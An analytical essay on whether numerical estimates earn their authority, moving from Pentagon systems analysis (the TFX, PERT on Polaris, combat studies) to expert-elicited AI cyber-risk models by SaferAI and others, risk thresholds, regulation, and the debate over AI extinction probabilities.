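The $1 billion saving was a rough estimate by Albert Blackburn, who monitored the programme for the Pentagon's research director. McNamara said the prospect of saving it would have "evaporated" if he had picked Boeing. Yet in their memorandum to him, the civilian secretaries put the saving over developing two separate versions at $623 million for General Dynamics and $397 million for Boeing. Their figures do not cover the same costs as the $1 billion, but they suggest that choosing Boeing would have sacrificed a little over a third of the saving, not all of it.

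It is much less clear that the numbers persuaded anyone. In a statement that Aviation Week (1963) printed, McNamara said he had relied on a "judgment" that the General Dynamics aircraft would be cheaper and more dependable. His opponents also saw the decision as a judgment. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Is the Stage Being Set for a Political Power Grab* accepted his right to place the contract but attacked his judgment in overruling the board. General LeMay testified that he had expected to hear some reason he had overlooked, but nobody gave him one. McNamara prevailed because he had the legal authority to decide.

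The TFX is also a doubtful example of systems analysis. Enthoven denied that systems analysis had anything to do with it, and Acquisition Talk's *DoD programs are over-analyzed, yet decisions remain superficial and shallow* (2022) ridicules his denial. Talbot and Lewis, in *The TFX Decision* (1992), partly support him, noting that his office lacked the authority and staff to review such requirements until 1965. But they took this from Enthoven and Smith's book, so it is not independent evidence. According to Kirkus Reviews (1968), Art called the choice typical of McNamara's new approach but less rigorous than most of his judgments. The New York Review of Books suggested a different motive, pointing out that the contract rescued General Dynamics from serious financial trouble and that two of the officials who overruled the board had links to the company or its home city. The Senate hearings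 of 1963 produced no evidence of impropriety.

Time reported that the Pentagon later confirmed the aircraft would cost two to three times as much as expected. Congress stopped paying for the Navy's version in 1968, which ended the hope of one aircraft for both services. These problems do not show that the officers were right about Boeing, because its design would have had to meet the same conflicting requirements.

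Art's argument therefore explains how McNamara took control better than it explains why people believed numbers. The officers also learned to use such analysis, and by 1966 the Navy was defending its nuclear carriers with its own studies. A rule that every proposal needs a calculation can do more lasting harm to new ideas, because there is little about them to calculate. The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who had helped to evaluate the Polaris missile, had "grave doubts" that anyone would have developed Polaris under such a rule.

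### The schedule nobody used

The Navy office that did develop Polaris became famous for its own numbers. In 1957 it introduced the Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT), a method of estimating how long a project will take when the length of each task is uncertain. In the standard version, an engineer gives an optimistic, a most likely and a pessimistic time for each task, and a formula combines them:

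expected time = (optimistic + 4 × most likely + pessimistic) ÷ 6

If engineers guess that a valve will take 4, 6 or 14 weeks, the expected time is (4 + 24 + 14) ÷ 6 = 7 weeks, with the middle guess counted four times. A computer adds up the expected times along each chain of dependent tasks, and the longest chain gives the finishing date. All the durations begin as engineers' opinions, but a visitor sees a date and a chart.

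In *The Polaris System Development*, Sapolsky (1972) found that PERT served at least as much to protect the programme from outside interference as to manage it. In his interviews, which Laufer and Russell (2014) quote, none of the contractors' executives said they had used the data from the original system, and many thought the Navy's technical officers had. The technical officers denied it and said the programme evaluators had used the data. The evaluators said the Navy's representatives at the factories had, and those representatives thought it must have been someone else.

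The Navy advertised PERT as the first management tool of the nuclear and computer age, and by 1964 there were almost 1,000 books and articles about it. Peter Morris, a historian of project management, found considerable evidence that the Navy had deliberately oversold the method to keep Congress and other critics at a distance. Sapolsky concluded that it "mattered not whether the parts of the system functioned or even existed," because the Navy office won its battles for money and priority, and kept auditors away, as long as the right people believed in the system.

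Sapolsky's account of Polaris offers the best historical evidence of borrowed authority, because it covers both how useful the numbers were to their intended users and what others thought of them. But his witnesses were looking back, and people may not like to admit that paperwork helped them. Polaris also flew successfully in 1960, so auditors may have left the office alone because it was producing a missile. Another scholar, Stout, noticed that this success also lent authority to PERT. Admirers knew that Polaris had succeeded and thought that it had used PERT, so they mistakenly gave PERT part of the credit.

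### Studies as ammunition

PERT protected one programme, but by the 1970s every part of the Pentagon could defend itself with numbers. Stockfisch had already shown how weak the studies' combat data were, and in *Incentives and Information Quality in Defense Management* (1976) he tried to explain why the studies were so poor. He put more blame on the people who wanted the studies than on the analysts who wrote them. Rival offices were fighting over budgets, and he called knowledge and information their "ammunition".

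The Defense Department spent $176.1 million on studies and analysis in fiscal year 1974. The armed services sponsored $144.8 million of this, and the Secretary's staff and the joint agencies sponsored the rest. Only about half of the total went to studies of strategy, tactics and equipment, the subjects on which analysts used combat models most directly. The other half covered subjects such as logistics, manpower and intelligence, so not all of the money went toward disputes between departments. The total excluded the studies that companies did while developing weapons, which Stockfisch estimated at another $80 million a year.

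In his explanation, subordinates know that their superiors will use their reports to decide who gets money. Suppose two branches each have a missile that will probably hit 40 per cent of the time. Nobody has tested either missile in realistic conditions, so a claim of 60 per cent is hard to refute. If one branch claims 60 and the other reports 40, the honest branch loses money. Superiors expect exaggeration and demand more detail, but this gives the branches more figures to adjust. Each branch can exaggerate without lying by choosing the most favourable of several defensible assumptions.

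Untested combat models made it easier to give judgments unearned authority, because nobody had an accepted way to reject a bad model. Rival offices could reach widely different conclusions with what Stockfisch called "superficially equal objectivity". He thought dishonest advocacy was older than computers, since earlier officers had used military history and memoirs to defend reputations. He contrasted the Pentagon with the operations researchers of the Second World War, whose clients needed correct answers because their lives might depend on them. He proposed to restore some of that incentive by giving each service a large fixed budget and more freedom to divide it, so a service that fooled itself would waste its own money.

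Auditors found much the same behaviour in individual studies. GAO's *Impartial Cost-Effectiveness Studies Found Essential To Selecting New Weapons* (1972) reviewed the analyses behind 16 major weapons and judged that many seemed designed to support the service that wanted the weapon. The Air Force, for example, compared its proposed A-X ground-attack aircraft only with its own fixed-wing aircraft, leaving out the Army's Cheyenne helicopter, the Marines' Harrier and two Navy aircraft. Congress took an interest in the omission, and a Pentagon review group examined the A-X, the Cheyenne and the Harrier together. GAO still considered such studies essential, because they made a weapon's advocates write down the need, the alternatives, the costs and the assumptions.

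If every office has a study, numbers no longer give any one office much advantage over its rivals, and an experienced official may discount all the studies. Numbers then mainly help bad studies compete with good ones, and help anyone with a study against anyone who cannot afford one. This gives numbers unearned authority, but not in the way the critics described, with an official believing whatever came out of a computer. Stockfisch showed that offices had reasons to produce misleading numbers, but he did not measure how often those numbers misled readers.

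### Numbers as a defence against distrust

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued more generally that officials adopt strict numerical rules when outsiders distrust them, and prefer to rely on their own discretion when their positions are secure. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for instance, made its cost-benefit rules for dams and harbours stricter as rival agencies and other opponents attacked its projects. French state engineers also calculated, but their elite standing left them more room for judgment.

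The Polaris office fits Porter's argument, since it publicised PERT to people who might interfere. So does McNamara's conduct over the TFX. He had the legal power to choose a contractor and could keep the figures in his head, but once senators suspected him of favouritism, he supplied a 32-page statement of his reasons. His use of analysis against the services fits less well, because he had more formal power than they did, but the argument still applies if he lacked the trust that officers had earned by fighting.

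If Porter is right, a large number of studies in a dispute is poor evidence that people find numbers persuasive. Officials may produce studies because having none would look worse, and their opponents may remain as suspicious as before. In 1969 the Senate had many calculations about missile defence and still split almost evenly.

### Testing numbers on officials

Experiments can separate the effect of a number from the rank of the person using it. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser reported what they believed was the first direct test in national security of whether numerical probabilities create an illusion of rigour. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 407 officials from two advanced military education programmes, mostly American officers of about colonel rank, and 3,017 members of the public online.

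In the first experiment, participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, drone strike or mission to help local forces. The experiment randomly assigned them to see probabilities in words or as equivalent percentages. In one version of the rescue, analysts thought it "likely", or 65 per cent likely, that the hostages were in a certain compound. If they were there, it was "very likely", or 80 per cent likely, that soldiers could bring them out alive. Participants then rated their support for acting, and for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales.

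The percentages did not make people more willing to act, nor did they strengthen whatever view the estimates supported. They should have done at least one of these if numbers give judgments false authority.

| Group | Change in support for action when probabilities were percentages |
|---|---|
| 208 officials, all scenarios | −0.10 (not statistically significant) |
| 199 other officials, hostage rescue only | −0.81 |
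| 1,458 members of the public, all scenarios | −0.45 |

People who saw percentages were also more willing to wait. In the second group of officials, average support for delay rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Friedman and colleagues did not establish why, but one possible reason is that readers can multiply percentages. If there is a 65 per cent chance that the hostages are there and an 80 per cent chance of saving them if they are, the overall chance of saving them is 52 per cent, which sounds much worse than "likely" and "very likely".

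Words can give a plan credit it has not earned. Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount how the Joint Chiefs assessed the plan to invade Cuba in 1961. Officers privately put its chance of success at about 30 per cent, but their written report to President Kennedy called this "a fair chance". The figure would have warned Kennedy more clearly, because he took the phrase to mean that the odds were favourable, whereas the report's author had expected readers to take it to mean "not too good".

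The second experiment's results were less favourable to numbers. Participants estimated the probability that 35 statements about world affairs were true, using either percentages or seven phrases from "remote" to "almost certain". The researchers scored each answer by the square of its distance from the truth, with lower scores being better. Giving a false statement a 90 per cent chance scores 0.9² = 0.81, while giving it 70 per cent scores 0.49. To compare the groups fairly, the researchers first converted percentages and phrases to the same small set of values.

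Officials who used percentages scored 14 per cent worse than those who used phrases, though other ways of converting the phrases reduced the gap to between 6 and 11 per cent. The percentages were too extreme, averaging 26 points from an even chance, against 19 for the phrases. Most of the gap came from the least accurate participants, and the more accurate half showed no significant difference. Training may help. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

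These results shift part of the criticism from readers to analysts. An analyst who writes "90 per cent" instead of "very likely" may express more certainty than the evidence supports, even when readers respond cautiously. This matters for studies that combine many such estimates, because readers may doubt the final figure without knowing which inputs were stated with too much certainty.

### Opinion against model

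The first experiment is good evidence against the simple claim that a percentage makes officials reckless, but it does not test the situation that most worried critics of systems analysis. In the rescue scenario, both groups read that the analysts' judgments were subjective and their information incomplete. By contrast, Acquisition Talk's *Does acquisition depend too much on assumptions, not enough on accountability?* quotes Captain Stanley Barnes's complaint that in real studies the key assumptions moved so far from the conclusions that people forgot how much depended on them. The participants also had no budgets to defend and no rival studies to read.

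The experiment also compared two ways of writing the same opinion, whereas Pentagon officials were often choosing between an officer's opinion and the result of a model that had opinions among its inputs. A closer test would give officials one estimate, such as a 60 per cent chance that a bomber gets through, and vary only its stated origin. Some would learn that it was an experienced officer's guess. Others would learn that it came from a computer model, and half of these would also learn that the model's main input was that officer's guess. If officials trusted the model more only when they did not know about the guess, the extra trust would be unearned, and Enthoven's remedy of stating assumptions would work. If they still trusted it more after learning about the guess, disclosure would not be enough.

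To judge whether numbers gave advice unearned authority in the 1960s, historians would need a record of what McNamara believed before and after he read a study, and of how he responded to equally good advice without numbers. The TFX record does not provide this. It shows him selecting some estimates and dismissing others, which he would also have done if he had already made up his mind.

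## How quantitative models of AI risk are built from expert estimates

In December 2025 SaferAI, a research organisation that works on managing AI risks, released nine models of AI-aided cyberattacks. It published one complete example with the reasons for its numbers, so readers can use Stockfisch's questions to find out which numbers were measured, which experts estimated and which the modellers chose. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents the models, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the general method.

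AI companies usually test what a system can do and add safeguards once it passes some level of ability. These tests do not measure how much harm would follow, or how much of it the safeguards would prevent. SaferAI wanted to estimate the harm in dollars a year, which required many numbers that nobody had measured.

### Choosing the attacks

The team first sorted cyberattacks by attacker, target and method. It graded attackers on RAND's five-level scale, which runs from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. After several rounds of discussion with four cybersecurity experts, it kept nine combinations. They include phishing by amateurs, sabotage of electricity networks, espionage by states, and ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment.

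The team chose what to model. It preferred attacks that had been common in the past, dropped unrealistic ones and near-duplicates, and kept only those in which it expected AI to help attackers noticeably. The last rule is sensible for finding where AI matters most, but it means that a rise in risk across most of the nine models would be weak evidence about cyberattacks in general. The team counted only economic damage, although it noted that attacks on critical infrastructure can kill people.

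Every model multiplies four factors:

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Separating the factors lets SaferAI distinguish AI that brings in new criminals from AI that makes existing ones more effective. The team then split the chance of success into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics. In these models, each step either works or fails, and an attack succeeds only if every step works. The models leave out partial successes, such as stealing half the files, which could still do plenty of damage.

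### A year of ransomware without AI

SaferAI's published example concerns groups of about ten experienced criminals who break into small firms through flaws in their web applications, then copy and encrypt the firms' files. The baseline is the damage these groups would do without significant help from AI.

| Factor | Best estimate |
|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 |
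| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% |
| Damage per success | $815,000 ($650,000 for recovery, $165,000 in ransom) |

Rounding the damage to $0.8 million, SaferAI multiplied these to get about $102 million a year.

SaferAI started its ransom figure from a survey by Sophos, a security company, which reported an average payment of $106,000 for firms of this size. SaferAI treated this as a median and wanted a mean, which a few huge payments can pull far above the median. In an earlier Sophos survey, the mean ransom demand was about five times the median, so SaferAI multiplied by that ratio and got $550,000. It then assumed that 30 per cent of victims pay, a figure it took from two other companies, although Sophos had reported 56 per cent.

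A reader can check how much that last choice matters. If 56 per cent paid a ransom, the average ransom per successful attack would be $308,000 and the total damage $958,000, an increase of 18 per cent. Recovery costs make up most of the damage, so a large error about ransoms has a small effect on the total. Enthoven said that stating assumptions makes this kind of check possible.

The team had less evidence for the steps of the attack. To estimate the chance that criminals who had broken in could collect useful files, it cited a report that only 17 per cent of small businesses encrypt their data, and settled on 90 per cent, with a range of 75 to 95 per cent. The report supports a high estimate, but no calculation produces 90 per cent from its figure of 17 per cent. One cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline model, and SaferAI usually accepted the expert's suggested changes.

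SaferAI also compared the result with outside data. The baseline implies that each group collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. Scaled up to the roughly 3,000 people SaferAI thought were in this business, that comes to about $600 million. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, put worldwide ransom payments in 2024 at $813 million. The comparison would probably have exposed a tenfold error, but it would not expose two errors that cancel out, such as twice the true number of attempts and half the true chance of success.

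### From test scores to attacks

SaferAI then chose two of more than 20 benchmarks, or standard tests, as a proxy for an AI system's usefulness to criminals. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. SaferAI took the state of the art in October 2025 to be scores of 55 per cent on Cybench and 12.5 per cent on BountyBench.

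The scores are measurements, but SaferAI also needed a scale of difficulty because it described each AI system by the hardest task it could complete. For Cybench, it ranked the tasks by how long the fastest human team took to complete each one. BountyBench had no such record, so a language model ranked the tasks in four ways, SaferAI combined the rankings, and an expert checked part of the result.

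SaferAI then matched each factor with one of the two benchmarks. Some matches are natural, because BountyBench includes breaking into public-facing software, which is how the criminals in the example get in. Others are weak, such as the match between ransom size and Cybench. SaferAI chose it because some of Cybench's puzzles involve encryption, but admitted that ransom size probably had little to do with either benchmark. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, yet late-2025 AI raised the estimated risk most in the scenario of phishing by amateurs, which depends on deception.

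### Nine experts

Nobody has data connecting a benchmark score to the number of successful attacks, so SaferAI used expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numerical estimates from specialists. It chose a version of the Delphi method, which Army analysts had applied to weapon scores in the early 1970s. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces the method's core principles to a 1963 paper by Dalkey and Helmer of RAND.

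SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked on only one of the nine models, which covered ransomware attacks on small firms. In a typical question, they estimated how likely the criminals were to complete a certain step with an AI system that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. They gave their lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay within the range. They then discussed their answers in a workshop run by superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, and estimated again.

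With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert had to answer 50 questions in each round. SaferAI reduced the work by leaving out steps that already worked at least 85 per cent of the time. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's own summary of the project, reports that this one scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, had a larger panel of 272 experts, but they ranked broad risks, which is less work for each person than making 50 technical estimates.

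The experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, and they disagreed more when the tasks were harder. Their probability estimates varied less, but SaferAI pointed out that this might only be because probabilities, unlike quantities, cannot exceed 1.

SaferAI also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as they might if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation between range width and distance from the average varied by expert from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts seem to have been just as sure of themselves when they were outliers. One expert gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline without it, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty. In a panel of nine, each person's answers make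 up 11 per cent of the final result.

### Language models as estimators

Nine scenarios required thousands of estimates, so SaferAI had a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, make them. The model answered as five invented cybersecurity specialists, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values. Eight of the nine scenarios have no other estimates of AI's effect.

For the scenario that both estimated, the language model's probabilities were on average within 6 per cent of the human experts' and never more than 15 per cent away, but its estimates of quantities were as much as 70 per cent lower. The risk model multiplies several quantities together, so these gaps compound. If the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage were each 70 per cent lower, the product would be about 37 times smaller. In the actual comparison, the human experts' estimate of the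 increase in total risk was in at least one case more than ten times the language model's. The language model also sometimes estimated that an AI able to solve a harder task would give less help, even though its instructions said that such an AI could solve the easier tasks too.

*Scalable Delphi* reported correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 between the estimates of language-model panels and known benchmark results. This is encouraging, but a correlation only measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. A panel whose figures were always 70 per cent too low would still have a perfect correlation. Nobody knows whether SaferAI's human experts or its language model gave more accurate estimates about ransomware, because SaferAI has not yet tested its risk models against records of real incidents.

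### Combining the estimates

SaferAI modelled each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked uncertain factors with a probability rule for each link. In a small invented example, an attack has two steps, and the attacker's AI is equally likely to be strong or weak. Each step works 80 per cent of the time with strong AI and 20 per cent of the time with weak AI, so each works half the time overall. If the steps were unrelated, the chance that both work would be 25 per cent. Because the network links both steps to the AI's strength, it gives 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 34 per cent.

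An analyst can also use the network to revise the probabilities in light of evidence. If the first step has worked, the chance that the AI is strong rises from 50 to 80 per cent, and the chance that the second step will work rises from 50 to 68 per cent. In SaferAI's networks, benchmark scores replace the distinction between a strong and a weak AI.

The last step is Monte Carlo simulation, or repeated random sampling. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from a curve fitted to that expert's answers, and multiplies the values. After many repetitions, the results form a range. For quantities, SaferAI used a curve whose mean follows the Polaris office's PERT formula, which counts the most likely value four times.

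These are the results for ransomware attacks on small firms, from 100,000 samples of the language model's estimates:

| AI available to the criminals | 5th percentile | Most common result | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A system that solves every benchmark task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The first range spans a factor of about 200. Dividing any of these figures by the $102 million baseline would be misleading, because SaferAI calculated the baseline by multiplying best estimates, without sampling. The separate factors are easier to compare. With late-2025 AI, the most common number of groups rose from 10 to about 12, attempts per group from 200 to about 215, and recovery costs from $650,000 to about $703,000. Much of the concern is about the upper tails, such as the 95th percentile of 58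 for the number of groups.

Late-2025 AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and a system that could solve every benchmark task raised it further. No single factor accounted for most of the increase. The estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large firms. The language model's explanation was that current AI tools might hinder or mislead skilled attackers. SaferAI found a second cause in the language model's ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline.

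Because the formula for the mean includes the maximum, a lower maximum can reduce the mean even when the most likely value rises. If the baseline for some quantity runs from 1 to 15 and is most likely 2, its mean is (1 + 8 + 15) ÷ 6 = 4. If the estimate with AI runs from 1 to 5 and is most likely 2.5, its mean is (1 + 10 + 5) ÷ 6 = 2.7, a third lower. At least some of the apparent fall in espionage risk therefore came from how a language model expresses uncertainty.

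SaferAI advised readers not to base decisions on its exact numbers. Its "state of the art" is also more than a year old. In February 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length grows almost sixfold in a year, and two later models did much better than the trend. Readers can allow for this by entering higher benchmark scores, but only until AI systems can solve every task in the two benchmarks.

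### Five uncertain factors

The width of a range such as $8.8 million to $1.75 billion depends partly on an assumption that no expert on the panel had to estimate. Suppose a simpler model multiplies five factors: 20 groups, 100 attempts each, a 10 per cent chance of getting in, a 25 per cent chance of finishing the attack and $1 million of damage. The best estimate is $50 million a year. For each factor, an expert is 90 per cent sure that the true value is between half and double the estimate.

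If all the errors run in the same direction, the product is wrong by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and they will partly cancel. For lognormal factors, whose logarithms follow a bell curve, the uncertainty of the product is then 2 to the power of √5, or about 4.7. More generally, if every pair of errors has correlation ρ, it is:

2^√(5 + 20ρ)

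| Relation between the errors | Uncertainty factor | 90% range | Mean | Chance of more than $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 4.7 | $11 million to $236 million | $78 million | 0.7% |
| Partly related (ρ = 0.5) | 14.7 | $3.4 million to $733 million | $189 million | 8% |
| All together (ρ = 1) | 32 | $1.6 million to $1.6 billion | $460 million | 14% |

The expert's estimate of each factor is the same in every row. The mean still rises almost sixfold, because the very large results pull it up, and the chance of passing a $500 million limit rises about twentyfold. Assuming independence is therefore a judgment that can affect the result more than most of the estimates do.

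SaferAI's models fall between the first and last rows. SaferAI's summary lists independence as the models' most notable simplifying assumption, but the computer draws all the factors in a sample from the same expert. An expert who is pessimistic about everything therefore produces very high totals, and the range reflects this. Once the computer has picked an expert and a benchmark score, the remaining errors are independent.

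Jackson, Raman and colleagues, researchers from SaferAI and the University of California, Berkeley, wrote *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) after a workshop with 22 experts. They wrote that most current models assume their factors are independent and that this is "rarely justified". For instance, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. But accounting for these correlations would require an estimate for each pair of factors, and five factors have 10 pairs while ten have 45. Poor estimates could add more uncertainty than they removed. Jackson and colleagues saw this as a reason to build models with fewer factors, and to run several models and see where they agree.

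### Asking about the outcome directly

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) used fewer steps to get from its respondents' judgments to a final answer. Its 2026 study, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, concerned programs that spread from computer to computer and destroy data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. GovAI identified the main obstacle to building such a worm as developing "elite exploits", which take over widely used software without anyone clicking on anything. It combined historical cases and a simple risk model with a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters.

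Respondents estimated the damage in 2026 under two scenarios, with and without AI that would let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop such exploits. Their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage was roughly three times as high if this ability were widely available. Median expected damage for the year was two to five times as high, reaching tens of billions of dollars. GovAI warned that the sample was small and the evidence fragmentary.

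With this design, the modeller does not have to assume anything about correlations, because each respondent accounts for them privately, but readers cannot see how. The answers are also conditional on AI providing the ability, so estimating the overall risk also requires an estimate of how likely that is.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* used a similar design with 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

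SaferAI is now applying its method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which discusses using the method for biology, notes that cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of records on software flaws and break-ins. Biologists have no comparable database of attacks, so their estimates would have to rely much more on reasoning about events that have never happened.

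### When is a risk too high?

Even with a perfect estimate of risk, a company must still decide how much risk should make it stop. In a Berkeley paper from January 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues examined the limits that AI companies had set for themselves. Most used undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant", but a few contained numbers. The AI company Magic set its limit at a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's costs for tasks such as finding new software flaws. An early version of OpenAI's framework proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity at important cyber tasks, but OpenAI later dropped the figure.

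The Berkeley team also objected that many companies compare a new system with existing AI rather than with a world without AI. Suppose a company accepts any system that raises expected damage by less than 25 per cent over the last one. Five successive systems that each raise it by 20 per cent would all be accepted, and expected damage would end up about 2.5 times as high.

The team proposed using Bayesian networks to estimate the probability that a risk is low, medium, high or intolerable. Its networks would include defences, which SaferAI's models hold constant. They would also combine expert opinion with data by counting an opinion as a number of observations, with a larger number the more the analyst trusts the expert. For example, an expert might think that a type of attack works 30 per cent of the time, and investigators might then record 20 successes in 40 real attempts. If the analyst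 counts the opinion as 10 observations, the new estimate is (3 + 20) ÷ 50 = 46 per cent. Counting it as 100 observations gives (30 + 20) ÷ 140 = 36 per cent from the same data.

Large networks also need many estimates. A factor that depends on five others, each with three possible states, needs a separate set of probabilities for each of 243 combinations. The Berkeley team expected researchers to start with small networks that answer narrow questions, and illustrated its approach with phishing. It called the choice of what counts as intolerable "a societal, not statistical, challenge".

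### What the law asks for

Governments have begun to require risk assessments without settling how companies should do them. The Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring models like SaferAI's. Companies that sign it agree to model and estimate the systemic risks of their most advanced systems using "state of the art" methods. But the code does not define these methods, and in their September review, Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what they are.

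California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess catastrophic risks and publish the results. It sets numerical thresholds for severity, defining a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. As Jackson and colleagues summarise the law, a risk counts if it could "plausibly contribute" to such an event, so a developer can argue about what is plausible without calculating a probability. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks that deal with severe harms and to report serious incidents.

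According to Jackson and colleagues, none of these rules prescribes a numerical method. SaferAI has begun working with the European Commission and several government AI safety institutes, so its models may influence what regulators accept as the state of the art.

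## The same charge against AI risk estimates, and the replies

SaferAI's models deal with crimes that happen every day, but other researchers have estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction, for which there are no past cases. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University objected to these estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argued that forecasters were laundering speculation through "pseudo-quantification", and that readers gave the results too much credit because people trust a risk estimate more when it has a number. They pointed out that if they announced an 80 per cent chance that aliens would land within ten years, everyone would ask for the evidence.

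They accepted forecasting as research but objected to governments acting on the forecasts, because a government that limits people's freedom owes those people reasons they can examine. Their example was a restriction on releasing AI models openly, which would burden companies and users now to guard against a speculative future danger.

### Frequencies, theory and track records

Most risk estimates come from counting past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, and the answer might vary by 20 per cent depending on which records it uses. Forecasters looking for cases comparable to AI have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that none of these helps anyone estimate whether researchers can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

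A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact big enough to threaten humanity, but scientists can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. Some AI forecasters have tried something similar by assuming that a human-level system needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor found this approach much shakier than the physics of asteroids, and it cannot show whether people could control the system.

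That leaves personal judgment. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. They gave these estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

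Few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid people for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found mostly the kind of speculation that anyone interested in AI might offer.

A good record on other questions doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of very unlikely events can be trusted. Narayanan and Kapoor used a thought experiment to show why. One forecaster always gives the true probability. Another knows it too but never gives a figure below 1 per cent, and so reports a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. They answer separate sets of questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they are scored by squared error, as Friedman and colleagues scored their officials, their average scores differ by about 0.0000003, while luck shifts the score on a single question by about 0.3. Each would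 have to answer on the order of a trillion questions before the better forecaster had a 95 per cent chance of scoring better.

The number is so large partly because the two answer different questions, which adds a lot of luck to the comparison. If both answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough, or about 800 if every event had a true chance below 1 per cent. A tournament could include 800 questions, but the organisers would have to find suitable ones without knowing the true chances, and a good record on rare earthquakes or coups would not show much skill at predicting what AI will do.

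Narayanan and Kapoor also suspected that the estimates were too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. One common scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, which encourages higher estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor did not measure any bias, and they deliberately set aside reasons forecasters might guess too low. They think the burden of proof lies with people who want restrictions.

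### Whether doubt favours doing nothing

Some readers objected that uncertainty works in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development was unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a forecast. Suppose a safety rule costs $10 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The rule is worth its price only if the chance of the disaster is above 1 per cent, because 0.01 × 0.1 × $10 trillion = $10 billion. Anyone who rejects the rule as too expensive is therefore treating the chance as below 1 per cent, even if they never state a figure.

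Narayanan and Kapoor recommended policies that would make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk were negligible. This resembles the a fortiori test, in which an analyst settles every doubt against the option they favour. Cheap measures with other benefits can pass such a test, but a costly precaution whose only benefit is reducing the risk of extinction could not.

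Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, replied that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts. They use words such as "negligible", which readers interpret differently, as President Kennedy did with "a fair chance". She argued that numbers put a forecaster's reputation at stake and let other people see how the forecaster responds to news. In her example, a sceptic puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and a worried person puts it at 10 per cent. Then an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had given such an attack a 1 per cent chance, raises the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. The worried person, who had given it 80 per cent, hardly changes theirs.

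The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1 per cent chance of an attack that would leave the risk at one in a thousand implies a risk of at least one in 100,000 today, ten times the sceptic's figure. The error is in Hickman's own example, but it supports her argument, because nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had only called the risk negligible.

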